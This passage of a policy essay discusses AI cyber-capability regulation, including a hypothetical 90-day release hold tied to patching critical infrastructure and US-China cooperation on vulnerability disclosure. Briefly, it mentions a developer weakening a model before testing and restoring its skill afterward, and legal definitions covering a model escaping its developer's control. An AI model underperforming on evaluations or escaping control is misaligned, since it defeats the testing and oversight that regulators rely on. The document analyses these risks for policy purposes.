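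The California and New York laws' definition of catastrophic risk also fits cyberattacks poorly. It covers a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. It may not cover an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs the model.

The European Union has gone further. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, more than twice the estimated cost of a six-week hold. The Commission could perhaps count unpatched systems in Europe's hospitals as part of a model's risk, but the Act provides no way to measure readiness.

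### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei's June proposal to let the government block unsafe models took aviation regulation as its example. The November outline goes further, because it would also let the government block training and internal use. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
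2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block one that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier company hosts outside evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

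None of these makes a release wait for repairs to other people's computers.

According to Johnson, Amodei considers two ways for the government to slow AI down. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could pause the training and deployment of new models until companies have developed matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers pauses because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary.

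The incentive works because a company that builds safeguards faster can resume sooner, whereas a limit on computing power applies however careful the company is. A readiness test would weaken that incentive, since a developer can't install patches at someone else's power station, though it could still pay for repairs. In the 10% example, each week of waiting costs about $130 million in sales, so a developer could afford to spend tens of millions on repairs to release a week earlier. But those repairs would also help rivals who had paid nothing. A regulator could avoid this by charging every frontier developer a fee and funding the repairs itself. New York already plans to charge developers for its regulator's costs.

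Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had proposed one in a draft bill that leaked in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the bill would require the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of releasing it.

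Under that draft, officials would struggle to delay a release because of waterworks with unpatched software. They would have to show that a disaster was imminent, when they might know only that thousands of machines were vulnerable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

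The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Amodei, by late November, was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. That would leave room for a state to try a readiness test.

Other federal bills focus on AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Another July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, lawmakers proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a federal department to police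 the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### Adaptation buffers

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers who find dangerous abilities in a model stop related work and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Those thresholds concern the model's safety, but a law requiring cyber readiness could also use thresholds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that changing what AI can do isn't enough, and that society also needs to become better at adapting to it.

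The closest idea to a readiness test is the "adaptation buffer" that policy researcher Helen Toner describes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This is the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. The first model with the ability may need an enormous data center, but matching that ability soon takes much less computing power. Toner notes that a high-end gaming chip is often enough a couple of years later. She therefore thinks governments can't keep such abilities from attackers indefinitely and should use the buffer to prepare.

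The buffer for hacking in 2026 was much shorter than two years, since open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in roughly 16 to 30 weeks. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, as a deployment hold does, or researchers can forecast the ability earlier. Three months' warning before a three-month hold would give owners six months for general repairs, and the warning would cost the developer no sales. At the 60-day halving pace used earlier, owners would finish about 88% of the work in six months, compared with 65% during the hold alone.

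Toner would use the time to help infrastructure operators change their security practices, build new AI skills into defensive products and plan for recovery from major attacks. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she isn't a cybersecurity expert. Neither her sketch nor the two earlier papers include a full certification scheme, with rules for who certifies readiness, what they measure and what happens when time runs out.

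### What a readiness certificate might look like

The following hypothetical law fills in those details.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Which models have to wait? | Those clearly better at hacking than any model attackers can already use |
| Which operators count? | Makers of widely used software, and the larger power, water, hospital, telephone and banking organizations |
| What do assessors measure? | The share of machines on which owners have dealt with a fixed list of dangerous flaws |
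| What is the target? | 80%, giving more weight to operators that serve more people |
| Who certifies it? | A federal agency, using outside assessors that it chooses and pays |
| What is the longest delay? | 90 days from the submission of a finished model |
| What happens at the deadline? | The developer may release the model, provided it has passed a separate model-safety test |

Assessors would do better to count completed repairs than to test whether the held model can break into copies of the operators' networks. A utility that had done everything reasonable could still fail such a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the well-defended Zero Energy range suggests. On the first day, the agency would use the held model to help choose the most dangerous flaws, then send the details privately to the operators and software makers.

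To calculate the score, regulators would multiply each operator's share of the people served by the proportion of its machines that it had dealt with, then add up the results. An operator that serves 30% of those people and has dealt with half of its machines would add 15 percentage points. Software makers would need a separate check that their patches were ready, since one maker's software may run on everyone's machines.

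A 90-day limit restricts how high the target can be:

| Target | Days needed if owners patch half of what remains every 60 days | Days to patch half needed to finish by day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60 | 90 |
| 80% | 139 | 39 |
| 90% | 199 | 27 |
| 95% | 259 | 21 |

At the 60-day pace, owners would miss the 80% target by almost two months. But they can also protect a machine from outsiders by disconnecting it from the internet. If they disconnected half the machines at the start and patched the rest at the usual pace, they would reach 80% on day 79. The certificate should therefore count disconnected machines toward the target.

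A 90-day wait is also slightly shorter than the minimum of 16 weeks that open-weight models needed to match Mythos Preview. It would still cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in sales in the 10% example.

Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless officials objected. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for approval instead. Waiting makes sense for a drug because the company can run another trial if officials need more evidence. An AI developer can't make the repairs needed for cyber readiness itself, so the rule should allow release by default at the deadline. Officials could ask a court for one 30-day extension, and the court should weigh both the harm of releasing the model and the harm of delaying it.

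### Three difficult cases

Suppose a water utility serves one in every thousand people covered by the scheme and has to keep its pumps running for the next five months. If every operator had to pass, this utility alone would delay the model's release until the deadline. If 200 operators each had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them would do so is 13%. Under the weighted score, this utility could lower the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

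Letting release go ahead before every utility is ready keeps the slowest one from blocking it but leaves that utility's customers exposed. The agency should send engineers to disconnect the utility's equipment or put a guarded connection in front of it. It should also keep each utility's results secret, because a public list of unprepared utilities would help attackers choose targets.

The overall score could also be good even if one industry had done almost nothing. The law could require at least 60% in each industry, but then one slow industry could delay the release. Water companies might not be able to reach 60% by patching, because 42% of the known flaws in US water equipment have no fix. If each flaw affected the same number of machines, patching alone would reach at most 58%. A lower minimum for water would be more realistic than one the industry could never meet.

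Now suppose a Chinese company publishes an equally capable open-weight model on day 30. Attackers can use it immediately, so the American hold should end as soon as government testers confirm that the models are comparable. The testers would have to work quickly. The AI Security Institute published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after Moonshot had promised to release the weights. A similar delay would keep the American model from ordinary defenders until day 60 for little benefit.

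Most of the vulnerable systems would still be unpatched on day 30. The Chinese release makes patching them more urgent, so operators need patching deadlines that extend beyond the end of the hold. CISA's patching orders don't bind private utilities and hospitals, so Congress would have to require these operators to patch, and probably help fund the work.

The developer may also keep improving its model during the wait. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks a frontier model can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 90 days. The improved model might find flaws that weren't on the original list. A simple rule would let the developer sell only the version it submitted and require a new 90-day wait for any substantially better version.

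These waits could overlap. After the first three-month wait, a developer that submitted a better version every month could release one every month. Customers would stay three months behind the frontier, and defenders would have three months' notice of each version. But operators would have about three lists of flaws to work through at once, so the agency might need to combine them.

A certificate could go out of date even if no new model were released. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. Operators would then have to respond to an attack tool that no developer could hold back.

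### Gaming, capture and expertise

Everyone involved would have reasons to manipulate the measure. An operator could disconnect machines for an inspection and reconnect them afterward, or leave its worst machines off its inventory. A software maker could play down a flaw to keep it off the list. A developer could weaken its model before testing and restore the skill after release.

Unannounced checks would catch much of this. Suppose an operator claims to have dealt with 90% of its machines but has dealt with only 70%. If inspectors checked 40 machines at random and investigated when at least eight were still vulnerable, they would catch this operator about 94% of the time. They would wrongly suspect an operator that really had dealt with 90% about 4% of the time. Inspectors can't choose a machine that is missing from the inventory, so they would also need to scan the network. Developers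 would have to submit the version they planned to sell, and officials could test it again after launch.

Companies might also influence the regulator. A developer without a new model would benefit from a longer hold on its competitor, and security companies would want the certificate to require their products. Lawfare reports that startups argue their compliance costs can still rise under laws limited to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. This scheme would affect few startups directly, because a model no better than those already available wouldn't have to wait. Writing the target and the deadline into law would give companies less to lobby the agency about, although they could still lobby Congress.

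The agency should choose the assessors because operators would prefer lenient ones. Hashim quotes a similar warning from Charlie Bullock of LawAI about Anthropic's draft bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to make good decisions. In his June essay, Amodei acknowledged that this can make regulation ineffective and burdensome, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Checking whether a machine has a patch is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, and many ordinary security auditors could do it. Choosing which flaws to check for is harder, since attackers exploit only a small share of them.

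The agency would therefore need technical staff who could use the withheld model and challenge its developer's claims. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there must be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". The AI Security Institute shows that a government can build such a team, although the institute doesn't inspect waterworks.

A broader objection concerns how much power this would give a government. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of nuclear nonproliferation, which has required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. A 90-day hold is much less ambitious, since it applies to a few large companies and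 doesn't try to permanently stop an ability from spreading. But if other organizations weren't ready, it would still keep a company from selling a product that had passed its own safety test. A government should have good evidence that the delay will lead to repairs before it takes that power.

Officials could gather some of that evidence without a new law. The next time a developer voluntarily held back a model, officials could list the flaws, ask a sample of operators to take part and measure repairs each week. They would then know whether owners needed 79 days to reach 80%, or closer to 139, before tying release dates to the result.

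## Could the United States and China fix vulnerabilities together?

The United States and China already fix some vulnerabilities together, although they never agreed to. Both countries run Linux, Java and thousands of other shared programs, so when a maintainer repairs one, American and Chinese banks can install the same patch. A flaw that stays secret also endangers both countries. In November 2026 someone found a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of the largest American companies use (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). China's Alibaba also relies heavily on Java.

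The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years so that it could use it for spying. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many Windows users hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool against British hospitals and, according to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, nearly 30,000 institutions in China.

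### Disclose a flaw or keep it?

A government that finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker or keep it for spying. According to Healey and Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026), the United States was one of the earliest and heaviest users of zero-days, but even the NSA's hackers thought some were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker.

Suppose a state can keep a flaw for 12 months, and spying with it is worth 1 unit a month. If a rival finds the same flaw, its attacks do the state 3 units of damage a month from then on. Disclosing the flaw is worth 0, because neither country can use it for long afterward. If the rival has a chance *p* of finding the flaw within a year, and the rate of discovery is constant, it will have the flaw for an average of 12 + 12*p*/ln(1 − *p*) months. The value of keeping the flaw is 12 minus three times that average.

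| Chance that the rival finds the flaw within a year | Average months the rival has it | Value of keeping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 0.4 | +10.9 |
| 20% | 1.2 | +8.3 |
| 50% | 3.3 | +2.0 |
| 90% | 7.3 | −9.9 |

A 2017 RAND study put the yearly chance that someone else finds a given flaw at about 6%, and a Harvard study that year estimated 15% to 20%. At those rates, keeping the flaw secret has a large advantage, which disappears once the yearly chance reaches about 58%.

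Nobody has published a comparable rate for 2026, but the rate is probably much higher for flaws that ordinary models can find. AISLE and Anthropic, for example, each found the same OpenSSL flaw. A researcher has also used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to discover new vulnerabilities, according to Aspen Digital. Criminals with open-weight models, not just rival governments, can find such flaws. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language argues that keeping a report confidential matters much less now that attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws.

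Valsorda's argument is weaker for flaws that only the newest model can find. If the US government has a model that China won't match for five months, it could use a new flaw to spy for those five months and then disclose it, for a gain of 5. A deployment hold therefore makes it more tempting to keep flaws secret, at least for a while. But the government has to guess when China will catch up. If a Chinese agency secretly found the flaw after two months, the same plan would lose 4.

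AI has mixed effects on the value of a secret flaw. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, warns that spies may have fewer flaws to use, which would make each remaining one more valuable. But a government with a good model can replace a lost flaw more easily. If a program has hundreds of undiscovered flaws, disclosing one barely protects anyone, so a joint repair effort would have to fix many of them.

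The calculation also depends on how much each country uses the software. If a rival's attacks would do only 0.5 units of damage a month to a state, leaving the flaw unreported is worth 6 units to that state, even if the rival has had the flaw from the first day. Neither government has much reason to report flaws in products that mainly the other one uses, so open-source software is a better place to start.

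If both governments know about a flaw in shared software and keep it secret, each gains 12 from spying and loses 36 to the other's attacks. Either would do better to disclose the flaw, even without an agreement, but neither knows what the other has found.

### How each government handles flaws

China requires software makers to report vulnerabilities in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule took effect in September 2021 and also covers foreign companies that sell software in China. It bans sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organization except the product's maker.

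In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports from the industry ministry to China's national cyber emergency center, which shares them with partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. That ministry runs many of China's hacking operations. Microsoft thought the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers used more zero-days in the year after it took effect. The timing fits, but Microsoft couldn't link particular attacks to particular reports.

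The ministry strictly enforced the rule's purpose in the case of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free Java tool that companies worldwide used. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the flaw in November 2021 and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains the tool. This was standard responsible disclosure, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry. Changes to China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 raised the fines for security failures and left the 48-hour rule in place.

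The American system covers flaws that government agencies find or buy, and private companies don't have to report theirs. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board of intelligence, law enforcement and civilian agency officials decides whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw. The NSA handles the paperwork. The White House published the rules in 2017, and its National Security Council oversees the process, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

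| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws covered | Those that makers learn of in their own products | Those that government agencies find or buy |
| Who hears first | The industry ministry, within 48 hours | Agencies on the review board |
| Who decides whether to use a flaw for spying | No published process | The review board |
| What the public learns | Nothing about flaws the state keeps | How many flaws the government disclosed |

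The US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to its first public count, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025. The count didn't include the flaws the government kept secret, so a foreign government can't tell whether the US disclosed nearly all the flaws it knew about or a small share.

The American board also works at a pre-AI pace, normally meeting once a month. If agencies found flaws as fast as Anthropic has been reporting them, at about 21 a day, the board would have about 640 to consider at each meeting. Healey and Daniel argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret because AI is finding so many. One sensible change would be to disclose flaws in widely used open-source software automatically, unless an agency can show that the rival is unlikely to find them soon.

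The US government has started another program, Gold Eagle, to coordinate repairs. It is the clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June, and its managers include the Treasury and CISA, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Gold Eagle could pass reports to foreign maintainers, but the White House describes its purpose partly as "advancing faster than adversaries", quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts said the government was promising too much, although the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Chinese officials could also reasonably ask whether American spies see the reports it receives.

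### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in September 2026 to create a way for their governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York a few days before Xi's state visit, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

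The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI) and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms but calls the technology AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

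In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This comes closest to addressing release dates, but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

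When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent then said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the move to strain relations. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

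The published terms don't mention vulnerabilities. The channel is for incidents, and by the time an incident happens, an attacker may already have used the flaw. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials could still use it to warn each other about a flaw.

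The United States and Russia set up a similar technical exchange in 2013. They agreed that their cyber emergency teams would share information about malware, and they opened a hotline between senior officials. Relations collapsed the next year over Ukraine, and the United States suspended the working group meant to develop the arrangement. An American–Chinese exchange could end just as quickly in a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

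The United Nations already has a norm on vulnerability reporting. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and share information about remedies. The norm is voluntary, sets no deadline and doesn't forbid governments to keep flaws secret, so both countries can claim to follow it. A group that wants to strengthen it could start by asking governments to publish how many flaws they keep secret.

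### Did Chinese companies get access or reports?

There is no public evidence that any Chinese software maker received trusted access to a leading American cyber model. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists no Chinese company among the Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic did not name about 40 of the early members, but a Chinese company is very unlikely to be among them, because since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, one aim of the project was to fix flaws before hackers and "adversarial governments like China" used similar tools to find them.

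Anthropic has reported flaws to hundreds of open-source projects. Chinese engineers may well have received some of those reports, since engineers at companies such as Huawei write a good deal of the Linux kernel. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has privately reported a flaw in a Chinese company's product to that company. Chinese users have benefited from the repairs to shared software, since anyone can install a new version of Linux.

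An American developer that wanted to report a flaw directly to a Chinese company would have to consider the 48-hour rule. If the flaw is in accounting software that only Chinese companies use, telling the maker protects those companies and gives Chinese spies little they can use abroad. But if the maker copied the faulty code from an open-source program used worldwide, the report could give Chinese spies a way into American systems before a patch exists. The developer can largely avoid this risk by reporting the flaw to the open-source project first and telling the Chinese company when the patch is ready.

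Microsoft has already made a similar change. It used to give security companies, including Chinese ones, early technical details of flaws so that they could prepare protections. In July 2025, Chinese hackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time those companies received the details. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but never publicly confirmed one. It then stopped giving sample exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, and now sends them a general description when it releases the patch.

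### Four ways to cooperate

| Arrangement | Could each country check it? | Could unpatched flaws leak? | Opposition at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report flaws to neutral maintainers | Yes, from public patches | Yes, but few people need the details | Low |
| Disclose matching secret flaws at the same time | Only partly | Yes, if the matching method fails | High, from spy agencies |
| Warn each other before releasing powerful models | Yes, after the release | No | Moderate, from developers |
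| Don't attack civilian infrastructure | Rarely | No | Moderate, from the military |

Reporting to neutral maintainers is the easiest of the four, because it already happens and both countries' laws allow it. China's rule lets a Chinese researcher report a Linux flaw to Linux's maintainers, but probably not to an international clearinghouse in Geneva, which didn't make the product. The researcher's employer might still have to tell the Chinese government, as Alibaba learned. But the government would probably have received that report anyway, and telling the maintainers too gets other countries a repair sooner.

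More reports are of little use if overworked maintainers can't deal with them. By November 13, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler. That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation agency, perhaps because of rushed patches. Both countries would help more by paying for reviewers and sending a tested patch with each report.

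Some maintainers would be justifiably nervous about patches from a rival state. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a volunteer using the name Jia Tan had spent over two years contributing to xz Utils, a compression tool in many versions of Linux, and had then added a backdoor. Many security researchers suspect a government was behind it, though nobody has proved which one. Maintainers could require reviewers from two countries to approve each security patch, which would make it harder to slip in a backdoor but would also slow patching.

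The two governments could also look for secret flaws that both have found. Each would convert its list into coded fingerprints, with the same flaw always producing the same fingerprint but the fingerprint not describing the flaw. They would compare fingerprints and report only the matching flaws to the maintainers. If each had 1,000 flaws and 200 matched, maintainers could fix those 200 while each government kept its other 800. In the earlier example, each country would gain 24 units per match.

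This would be hard to do safely. Two analysts may describe the same flaw differently, so their fingerprints wouldn't match. A government could also submit guesses, such as one fingerprint for every part of the Linux kernel, and learn from the matches which flaws the other knows. To prevent that, someone would have to check that every entry was a real flaw, and the checker would then know both governments' secrets. Neither government could tell what the other had left off its list. Spy agencies would have good reasons to object.

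Early warning of powerful models requires much less trust, because neither government has to share flaws. Each government would tell the other 30 days before a developer in its country released a model above an agreed level of cyber ability. In the 60-day patching example, owners could patch 29% of vulnerable systems if they used all 30 days. They could patch only 15% in the two weeks between Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the date by which it promised the weights. The governments could send these warnings through the new incident channel. Developers would worry about competitors learning their plans, and spies could learn from a warning that there was a new model to steal. The notice should therefore include little more than a date and a test result.

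A promise not to attack hospitals, waterworks and power grids would directly address the worst harm. Both countries have already accepted a UN norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. But in 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of US energy, water and transport organizations, in some cases for at least five years, to prepare for possible sabotage. China denied this. An intruder who waits without doing damage may be spying or preparing an attack, and the victim can't easily tell which. The promise also wouldn't restrain criminals.

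A 2015 agreement on hacking between the United States and China had mixed results. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese break-ins, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it.

Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an article that calls for a coordinated international effort by governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency teams. A realistic version for the United States and China would combine reporting vulnerabilities to neutral maintainers with early warning of powerful models.

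### Repair without agreed release dates

The United States and China can fix flaws in the software they share without agreeing on when companies release their models. In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without consulting China and reported the flaws it found in shared software. The resulting patches protected Chinese users too. Chinese developers could do the same with their next models before publishing the weights.

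Without agreed dates, though, owners don't know how long they have to install the patches before attackers get a model that can find the same flaws. The work is still worth doing even if they have only two weeks, because they can keep patching after the release, and each patched system stays protected against the flaws the patch fixed.

China also has reason to suspect an American hold on a model's release. While Mythos Preview was unavailable to Chinese companies, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA with offensive operations. The Chinese government could see a hold for cyber hardening as extra time for American hackers. Repairs to shared software are some of the best evidence against that view, since each flaw a developer reports becomes less useful to the NSA as owners install the patch. The evidence would be stronger if the US government published how many AI-found flaws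 it had kept secret.
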